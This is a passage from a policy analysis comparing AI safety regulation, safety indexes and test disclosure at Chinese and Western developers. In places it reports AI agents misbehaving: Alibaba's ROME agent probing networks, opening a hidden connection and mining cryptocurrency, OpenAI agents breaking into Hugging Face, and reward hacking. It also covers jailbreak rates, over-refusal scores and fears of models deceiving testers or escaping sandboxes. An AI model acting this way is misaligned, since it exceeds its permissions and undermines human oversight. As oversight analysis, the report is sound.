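According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contains the first authoritative discussion of open weights. Its drafters warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to everything built on it. They proposed only to assess such flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 describes the problem more precisely: users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same passage, the drafters criticise closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their rules. This criticism suits a country whose companies mostly publish their weights, but it is fair.

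A separate section of 3.0 covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's software. It addresses stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory. OhmyNews compares the proposed remedies to personnel management. Each agent would receive an identity and only the access its job requires, a person would approve its high-risk actions, and its operator would cancel its credentials when it is taken out of service.

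Version 3.0 still covers much more than catastrophic risk. It lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk inherent in AI. It also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to use sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies may experiment and make mistakes. But China's standards committee is also writing about models that deceive their testers, which is evidence that Chinese officials worry about more than censorship.

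None of the three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare 2.0 to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but they expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster. Some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Within ten days of releasing version 2.0, TC260 was inviting organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

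### What has become binding since

TC260 made AI agents a priority for 2026. That spring it published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the report mainly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The committee has also set up a working group on AI safety, which discussed two mandatory standards at its first meeting, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Its 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

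One mandatory standard that China is preparing covers agent safety. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also describes a policy on agents that the internet regulator, the economic planning body and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It says developers must become better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. Inspectors would have little to measure in a requirement to become better, so enforcement will depend largely on the standard.

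The rules on ethics review could matter more for frontier models. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualification. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Unlike the chatbot filing, this duty begins before a model exists. AI Safety in China cautions that the measures' effect depends on details still to come, and a company's own committee may be reluctant to stop its most important project.

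Other recent laws add little on catastrophic risk. Rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, protect children and emotionally dependent users. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, partly "to support AI", according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI*. AI Safety in China found that the revision created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The revision raised the maximum penalties, but Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* (2025) notes that the regulator often calls a company in for an interview and lets it correct problems before penalising it.

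### What Europe, California and New York require

Western laws on frontier models are newer and work differently. They require a developer to look for and describe catastrophic risks, but mostly let the developer decide whether to release the model.

| Law | In effect from | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to include any trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
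| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers that train with over 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
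| China's 2023 measures | 15 August 2023 | Providers of public chatbots in mainland China | Assess and file before launch; remove illegal output |

The European act is the most demanding of the three Western laws. A Code of Practice explains how providers can comply, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reports for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act also binds companies that do not sign. Signatories must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must report their findings to the Commission. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ultimately order it to withdraw a model.

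California's law now requires large developers to have, publish and follow a safety framework, which was previously voluntary, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause, but a company that ignored such a promise while it was still in its framework would be breaking the law. New York's act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines to make them comply.

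These laws can apply to Chinese developers too. The European act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The American thresholds could be easier to avoid. A company with very capable models may still fall below them if it trains cheaply, or if it earns little because it gives its models away.

### Are the more regulated developers more careful?

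Chinese developers are more regulated in one important sense, because officials can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes testing. Californian officials receive a report and may learn of a problem at the same time as the public. A Chinese company must also employ people to write test questions, screen data and answer the regulator, whatever its founders think about safety.

But the extra care goes mainly into the harms that officials ask about. A company that spends months teaching its chatbot to handle questions about Taiwan has shown that it can change a model's behaviour when it must, but it may not have checked whether the model helps with pathogens. DeepSeek operates under these rules, and American government testers still found its safeguards weaker than those of closed American models. According to AI Safety in China, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also found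 that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

Wang Zhiwei, who works at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, told state media at the launch of version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). If guardrails are still not regularly tested, a completed filing is weak evidence that a model's guardrails would withstand a determined attacker.

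Content rules offer some protection against catastrophic risk. A model trained to refuse questions about terrorism will probably refuse some questions about explosives, and a company that keeps records of its training data can investigate a problem more easily. The strongest point in favour of the Chinese system, though, is that the government could extend it. The government already has a list of public chatbots, officials who test them and the power to suspend them. TC260 could add biological weapons to its 31 listed risks, require a separate bank of questions written by biologists, and set a pass mark for that bank alone, so that good answers on other subjects could not make up for bad ones on biological weapons. California would need a new law to give an official the same power over a release.

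In the same report, which 央广网 reprinted from the state broadcaster's CCTV News, Li Yangchun of the China Cyberspace Research Institute said the testing planned under version 3.0 combines self-assessment by companies, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The mandatory agent standard would give China a binding rule for what its own officials describe as a possible loss of control.

Extending the system would be harder than adding questions, however. Testing whether a model could help make a weapon requires specialists who can tell a correct protocol from a merely plausible one, as well as persistent attempts to get round the model's refusals. Testing whether it hides its abilities requires experiments that it cannot distinguish from ordinary use. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States. A chatbot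 can also pass with the help of filters that are missing when someone downloads the model's weights. The government would have to test open-weight models before publication and assume that users will remove the safeguards. This would delay some of the releases that it has encouraged.

Whether Beijing would accept that cost depends on how seriously it takes the danger, and the evidence is mixed. The think tank that tested the coding models also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of President Xi's July 2026 speech, the contributors doubted that his remark about loss of control showed concern about misaligned models as safety researchers use the term. By September, though, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, was calling for particular vigilance about models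 that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The regulator can act quickly once it decides something matters, as it did with chatbots in 2023, but on catastrophic risks it has so far published more analysis than enforceable limits.

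## How the FLI AI Safety Index grades them

Chinese and Western developers are hard to rank by their promises or the laws they work under, because both differ so much. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) offers an overall ranking, in which a panel of experts grades Chinese, American and European companies on one scale from A to F. FLI published its first index in late 2024 and now publishes about two a year.

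### How a grade is made

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards and how its model scores on a particular safety test. Most of the evidence comes from public documents such as system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. The staff also survey each company on matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers. They then compile everything into evidence sheets that show the companies side by side.

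The sheets cover six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9): how the models behave on safety tests, and what harm the company's products have done.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the published rules.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
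- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, and cooperation with governments.

Seven academics and governance specialists graded the developers for the Summer 2026 edition. Each graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into points (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

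The index's numerical scores are a better guide than its letter grades, because the letters appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 earns a C in the institute's table, since a C+ starts at 2.3. If three reviewers gave a company a D+, a D- and an F for Risk Assessment (1.3, 0.7 and 0 points), its average would be 0.67. A D- starts at 0.7, so the company would get an F even though two of the three reviewers passed it.

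Letting reviewers decide how much each factor counts has some merit, since a biosecurity specialist may rightly think that a missing weapons test matters far more than a missing bug bounty. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell from an average whether the reviewers broadly agreed or sharply disagreed.

### The scores

The table compares the Summer 2026 results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December 2025. The last two columns are from Summer 2026.

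| Company | Group | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Western | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Western | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Western | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Western | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | Chinese | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | Chinese | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
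| xAI | Western | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | Chinese | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Western | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The Summer 2026 edition is still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's home page. It covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### Comparing the groups

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the six Western ones 1.54. Almost all of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, practically the same as the Chinese companies, so the overall averages alone don't show that Chinese developers are generally less careful than Western ones.

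Leaving out the three best Western scores helps test whether Western laws, Western culture or a free press make companies more careful in general, though it would be an unfair way to compare China with the West. If they did, one would expect Meta, xAI and Mistral to benefit too, but on average these three do no better than the Chinese companies. This is only suggestive because each group has just three companies. Meta scores well above every Chinese company, and without it the average of the other two drops to 0.49.

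xAI and Mistral are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that Western developers are careful. xAI is American, keeps its best models closed and has published a safety framework. The reviewers nevertheless found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has the most demanding of the Western laws, and it signed the Seoul Commitments. It has no published framework, and the reviewers thought its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

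Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators are indeed hard for developers of open-weight models to meet. But Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish the weights of their best models, and both scored higher than Mistral.

The argument about a change of leader depends on who leads now and who would come next. The three high scorers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are also the companies whose decline people usually have in mind. If Z.ai or Alibaba took the lead from them, the leader's score would fall from between 2.0 and 2.7 to about 0.9. On this measure, the likely Chinese successors are less careful than the present leaders, as the argument assumes. But the score would fall further if xAI took the lead, and only a little if a crash ruined OpenAI and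 Anthropic but left Google in front. The index therefore gives much stronger grounds for worrying about the loss of these three companies than about the loss of a Western lead as such.

It also doesn't explain why those three do better. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute. Tegmark said it might be because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have been at it the longest, but he declined to speculate. Wealth cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta is much richer than Anthropic but scores half as much.

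### Changes since the previous edition

The Chinese companies' average score fell from 1.04 in Winter 2025 to 0.74 in Summer 2026, while the average of the top three companies fell only from 2.35 to 2.32. DeepSeek lost more than half its score. xAI fell almost as far, and Meta was the only company to improve.

Some of this may reflect changes in the method. The winter edition used eight reviewers and 35 indicators, according to the institute's two-page summary. The summer edition used seven reviewers, one of them new, and added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. The institute also gave the reviewers a summary of the new American state laws to help them judge what regulators now expect.

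The new indicators do not explain the Chinese decline, at least not at Z.ai, whose grade for Current Harms rose from a D to a C-. Its grades fell in three domains whose indicators had not changed: Governance and Accountability (from a D to an F), Information Sharing (from a C- to a D) and, most of all, Risk Assessment (from a D+ to an F). Compared with the Future of Life Institute's winter grades, Anthropic and OpenAI also fell in Risk Assessment, from a B to a C+. The reviewers may have become stricter as models became more powerful. Z.ai may also have published less about its newer model.

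A change of a few hundredths of a point, like Anthropic's, is meaningless when reviewers choose their own weights. A fall of half a point is harder to dismiss, but two editions are too few to establish a trend. Going further back adds little to the comparison between groups because the first edition covered only six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of past editions.

### Failing on tests, passing on behaviour

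All three Chinese companies got an F for Risk Assessment. According to the evidence sheets, the institute found no published tests on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or deceptive behaviour for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It found little more for Z.ai's GLM-5. Z.ai had reported a score of 43.2 per cent on a public test of finding flaws in software, but the institute did not count this as risk assessment. None of the three companies had a public programme that rewards outsiders for finding safety problems. The institute found just as little for Mistral, which also got an F. xAI got a D- for tests that one reviewer said had "gaping holes".

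The sheet hints that Z.ai tests more than it publishes. It says that the company released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Z.ai and Alibaba did much better in Current Harms, where each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta, xAI and Mistral. Z.ai and Alibaba earned about a third of their total points in this domain. Without it, they would score about the same as xAI.

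Their models did particularly well on two Stanford tests. HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1, the best of the eight models tested, against 0.96 for Anthropic's and 0.67 for Mistral's. AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under various laws and company policies. Z.ai's model scored highest on it, with 0.94, and Mistral's scored 0.40.

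High refusal scores can be misleading. HELM Safety includes questions that test whether a model balances helpfulness against harmlessness. Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on them, by far the lowest of the eight, which suggests that it refuses many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Training a model to avoid anything that sounds sensitive would produce this pattern, but the scores alone cannot show that this is the cause.

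The sheets also include a test made up of hazardous, expert-level virology questions that a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so a score of 100 apparently means that the model refused none of them. DeepSeek's model scored 100, Alibaba's 99.5 and Z.ai's 98.4, which is not apparent from the C- for Current Harms. But the results do not follow nationality, since Google's model also scored 99.5 and Mistral's 100, while xAI's scored 43.9 and Anthropic's 42.3.

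Chinese companies scored higher than Meta and xAI partly because of scandals at those two companies. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. Meta's new model had no results on the benchmarks, and a New Mexico jury had ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Much of this evidence came from lawsuits and investigative journalism, which are probably less likely to expose a Chinese company. The absence of similar scandals at Chinese companies is therefore weak evidence of better conduct.

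The sheets do list some Chinese incidents. DeepSeek left a database of more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. It never replied to the researchers who reported the leak, but closed the database within about half an hour. A Chinese government centre named Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more information about users than they had authorised.

Alibaba's incident is the most relevant to loss of control, a kind of failure that worries Western safety researchers. During training, without being told to, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity, and the company's researchers disclosed the embarrassing failure in a paper. The reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed it" and praised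 its openness about how its models misbehave.

Chinese law also helped the Chinese companies a little, because a 2025 standard requires them to label text and images made by AI. The institute credited all three for this, and it found no marking of AI-generated text at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The institute counted it against DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral that users can retrain their open-weight models to remove the safeguards, but it treated downloadable weights as good for privacy, because people can run such models on their own computers.

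### The charge of passivity

The institute advises all three Chinese companies, in identical words, to publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblower policy, and do safety research on their own initiative. It adds that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to a strategy of "complete passivity" toward the dangers of highly advanced AI. It says each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

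The reviewers' criticism seems fair on catastrophic risk, where China's binding rules so far require little and safety depends more on a company's own reasons for being careful. Where officials do require a good test, a developer that runs it to comply is as safe as one that runs it out of conviction.

The identical wording is less convincing as a description of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek individually, because it leaves out differences that the reviewers noticed. They found Z.ai more transparent than the other two and credited it with some safety research built into its products. Alibaba has safety staff in the team that makes its Qwen models and in its security department. The institute lists nothing to praise at DeepSeek.

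Some credit may also have gone to the wrong company. The evidence sheet lists survey answers under Alibaba's name about emergency drills, a duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba returned no survey. The answers probably belong to Z.ai, which did return one and which the institute praises for its incident preparations.

Some Western developers are passive about existential risk too. Meta, xAI and Mistral also got an F for Existential Safety, and the highest grade in that category was a D+. The reviewers judged that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, and that they scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

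### How far to trust the grades

The institute relies mostly on public information, and it admits that this makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F for Risk Assessment means "no credible assessment", but the reviewers could see only that the companies had published none. The three Fs are therefore good evidence of what Chinese companies publish but much weaker evidence of what they do. The same limitation can make Western companies look better than they are, because the institute cannot verify the claims in their system cards.

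The survey should have filled some of these gaps. The institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it a win for transparency when five companies answered the winter survey. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI, which had taken part before, did not. Nor did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and these four companies rank lowest. Not answering lowers a company's score, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators, but answering does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba.

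Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Half of those in Information Sharing measure whether a company has joined a particular voluntary effort, such as the G7's reporting process (China is not a G7 member), the EU's Code of Practice or the institute's own survey. No indicator is devoted to the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. This bias explains little of the gap between the top three and the Chinese companies. Leaving out Information Sharing reduces that gap only from 1.58 points to roughly 1.5.

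The institute has tried to correct for such bias. One of the seven reviewers is Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The evidence sheets also begin by describing China's rules, from binding laws down to drafts and political guidance, and summarise the relevant ones for each domain. The institute explains that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because the state expects different things of them. It also says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules.

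This account makes it less likely that a reviewer marks a Chinese company down out of ignorance of Chinese law. In Risk Assessment, though, it mostly supports the poor grades. The institute found no binding national rule on frontier risks. Shenzhen requires an assessment before high-risk AI is used, but its regulation does not cover these three companies, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang province. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but requires tests only for cyberattacks. So the reviewers probably did not overlook a legal duty that would have made up for the missing tests. An account of the law cannot supply the results of tests that a company has kept private or shown only to a regulator.

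Another weakness is that the index covers few companies. The institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models in April 2026 and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia were each represented. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company then had no model in the top ten. Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are missing, and adding just one company could change the Chinese average considerably. If a fourth Chinese company scored as high as Google DeepMind, the average would rise from 0.74 to 1.06.

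The index also grades no state-run developers, so it cannot support any claim about them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of those it leaves out, has published the kind of framework that the institute found missing at the Chinese companies it graded.

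## What developers test and publish

Three Chinese companies got Fs for Risk Assessment in the AI Safety Index, but the grades don't show whether they ran no tests, kept the results private or showed them only to a regulator. Outsiders can judge a company's tests only if it publishes them.

A company that does not test cannot know whether its model is dangerous. If it tests privately, it can act on the results, but outsiders would not know if the tests were weak or managers ignored them. Reporting the results to a regulator helps if officials understand them and can stop a release. China's chatbot filing works roughly this way, as do the reports that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the Commission.

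Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, asks whether a Chinese company would tell the public if its agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did. Chinese measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require public disclosure. American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either, so OpenAI and Anthropic were freer to stay silent than their openness might suggest. Colville also describes a public ledger in which Z.ai listed software vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.3. The company said it listed only flaws that were already public, but later removed the ledger and now says future findings will appear in state databases. Chinese developers that want to disclose their findings may therefore not be free to choose how they do so.

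### What silence tells an outsider

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a technical report that did not mention safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any before release, and called this extremely irresponsible if true. It also acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without disclosing it, and that "we have no way to know". The essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* says that DeepSeek did no documented testing, which is accurate, but readers can easily overlook the word "documented" and conclude that the company did no testing at all.

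When a company publishes no test results, its silence is stronger evidence that it did not test if most companies that test also publish. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a company tested its new model. Silence should lower that estimate to about 13 per cent if nine in ten companies that test also publish, but only to about 57 per cent if one in ten does. Silence from Google, whose closest rivals normally publish, is therefore more suspicious than silence from a Chinese company whose competitors publish little.

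A company may also withhold test results because they were bad, since it has more reason to publish good ones. Whatever the explanation, users and other governments cannot rely on tests they have not seen.

### The SemiAnalysis review

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose. Its October 2026 report, *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to the Reuters account in The Indian Express, the reviewers found a safety result for a specific model in only 31 cases (3.6 per cent). In nine of those cases (1.1 per cent of all the models), the result was available by launch.

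The reviewers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for results, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A result counted only if it concerned a named model and a topic such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It could be a number or a substantive conclusion, but not a general statement that the company had trained the model to be safe or had evaluated it.

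They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Another 13 fall between the two counts, presumably because the companies' safety statements were too vague to qualify. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an account in the Russian trade press, adds that 16 releases got their results only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The nine early and 16 late results total 25, not 31, and the account does not explain the difference.

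Even the nine launch documents contain little about catastrophic risk. Only four described how safely the model behaved, and only three included tests of its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The GLM-5.3 document came closest to a proper assessment of these dangers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have recently improved fastest. For 93 per cent of their releases, there was no published result.

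The figure of 1.1 per cent is easy to misuse. A developer often releases one model in several sizes and versions, and SemiAnalysis did not credit a result for the main model to its variants. A company that published a thorough assessment of its flagship but released nine smaller versions without one would score 10 per cent, even though it had tested its most dangerous model. Companies also differ in how they name and count versions, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking them by their percentages. The review includes 116 research models along with 741 intended for products, and some releases date from years when no model could have helped a terrorist much.

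There is also no published American figure to compare it with. OpenAI and Google release small and specialised models too, and would surely score well below 100 per cent on the same test.

SemiAnalysis also says that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding bears more directly on whether Chinese developers are careful, and it does not depend on the number of minor variants or on the weak models of 2021. It still covers only published tests, but it concerns the models and risks that matter most.

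### Counting companies instead of models

Concordia AI released its own annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China* (2026), on 14 July. It reportedly found that five of ten leading Chinese companies had published safety results between June 2025 and May 2026. This is compatible with the 3.6 per cent figure, which is a share of models rather than companies.

The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review released an average of about 95 models each. A company that published a safety result for just one of 95 models would count as a company that publishes, even though only about 1 per cent of its releases had results. Concordia AI's figure also covers one recent year, while the SemiAnalysis review goes back to 2021.

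Both ways of counting can mislead. A company can get into Concordia AI's favourable half with one result, even one unrelated to weapons or loss of control. SemiAnalysis marks a company down for every minor release it leaves undocumented. A better test of who handles dangerous models carefully would be whether each company published dangerous-capability results before or with its most capable models. On SemiAnalysis's evidence, no major Chinese company would yet pass if the results had to cover all three dangers.

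### What a Western system card contains

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish a system card or similar document with a major model. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026) describes these documents as public accounts of a model's capabilities and risks, the measures taken to reduce those risks, and the reasoning behind the release. A company has to connect these parts. If it reports that a model can help with biological weapons, readers will want to know which safeguards made its release acceptable.

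For example, OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, a model now far from the frontier, reports how often the model produced forbidden content, gave in to jailbreaks, invented facts or deceived users. It also covers the three dangers in OpenAI's safety framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI could not show that the model would help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as highly capable in biology and added extra safeguards, which the card describes.

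Several outside bodies also tested GPT-5 before release, and the card includes some of their findings. METR studied how well the model could work on its own, including whether it could speed up AI research dangerously. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looked for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio, an American one, tested the model's knowledge of biology. The British and American governments' AI institutes examined its biology and cyberattack abilities, and the safeguards around them. Outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff miss or would rather not see. But the company decides whom to invite, how much access they get and, in most cases, whether to wait for them to finish.

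The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testers.

System cards have serious limits, though. Samadi notes that some of the evidence that matters most for a release decision can remain inside the company. Results are also hard to compare. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks the index tracks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks. Most developers test in their own way, so a reader can learn a lot about each model but still not know which is safer.

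The leading American companies have also become more secretive about how they build their models. According to Fudan University's summary of the same index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, their models' parameter counts or the size of their training datasets. The index reports that this makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims. Chinese developers are often more open about how they build their models, publishing weights and detailed accounts of their engineering, though a company can do this and still disclose almost nothing about what it tested.

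### Thin and late reports in the West

Western companies have also released important models without the usual documents. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, lists two cases from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and published one about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI was slower than Google, launching Grok 4 in July 2025 and publishing its model card the following month.

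OpenAI's defence has some merit, since not every minor model needs a hundred-page report, but the company decides which models are minor. Google's lateness is harder to excuse, because people can misuse a model from the day it is available. Google's delay was shorter than the 42-day median for late Chinese results, but the two figures are not closely comparable, because Google's is a single case and the median covers only releases that eventually got a result.

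A long report can also follow hasty testing. According to Longterm Wiki, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing for some models from months to days. In a few days, testers may find that a model will not help with a dangerous task when asked in obvious ways, but they have little time to try less obvious ones. The published result may look the same as one from longer testing.

These lapses happened before California's law required large developers to publish such reports. China has no equivalent requirement, which may explain part of the difference between the groups from 2026 onwards, but it cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long system cards several years earlier.

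### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published safety results that September, in the supplement to a version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. The tests were serious, but the results appeared about eight months after the public could download the model. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, draws on what DeepSeek has disclosed about its data but gives the company zero for explaining how it acquires that data.

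Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points to an unflattering statistic in DeepSeek's own technical papers, showing that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on the company's model as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek says it has solved the problem with a "risk control system", but such a system can protect DeepSeek's own website and not downloaded copies of the model.

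DeepSeek also has a general document about how it trains its models. Arab48 reports that it mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks, an internal system for managing risk, and automatic filters and human review of training data. This is some evidence that DeepSeek does more safety work than the silence about V3.2 suggested. However, SemiAnalysis refused to count statements like this, which describe testing without specifying which model the company tested, on what, or how the model did.

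Chinese technical papers sometimes disclose safety problems while discussing other subjects. Colville searched them for accidents involving agents and found cases in which agents exploited network access that their test environments already allowed, or crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside company. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team wrote that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, is "an inevitable consequence" of training towards an imperfect goal. Researchers who write this are being open about the problem, but a customer cannot learn from a paper on training methods whether a particular model is safe to give access to company files.

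Publishing weights partly makes up for publishing few tests, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports on one such assessment, of DeepSeek's version 4.1, by the Chinese safety company Fangcun. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that open weights gave independent researchers more opportunities than closed systems do. He is right about access, though his company stands to benefit from more evaluation and the Chinese state owns the newspaper. Outsiders who have to wait for the weights can still warn users about a dangerous model, but they test it too late to stop its release.

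### CAICT's tests

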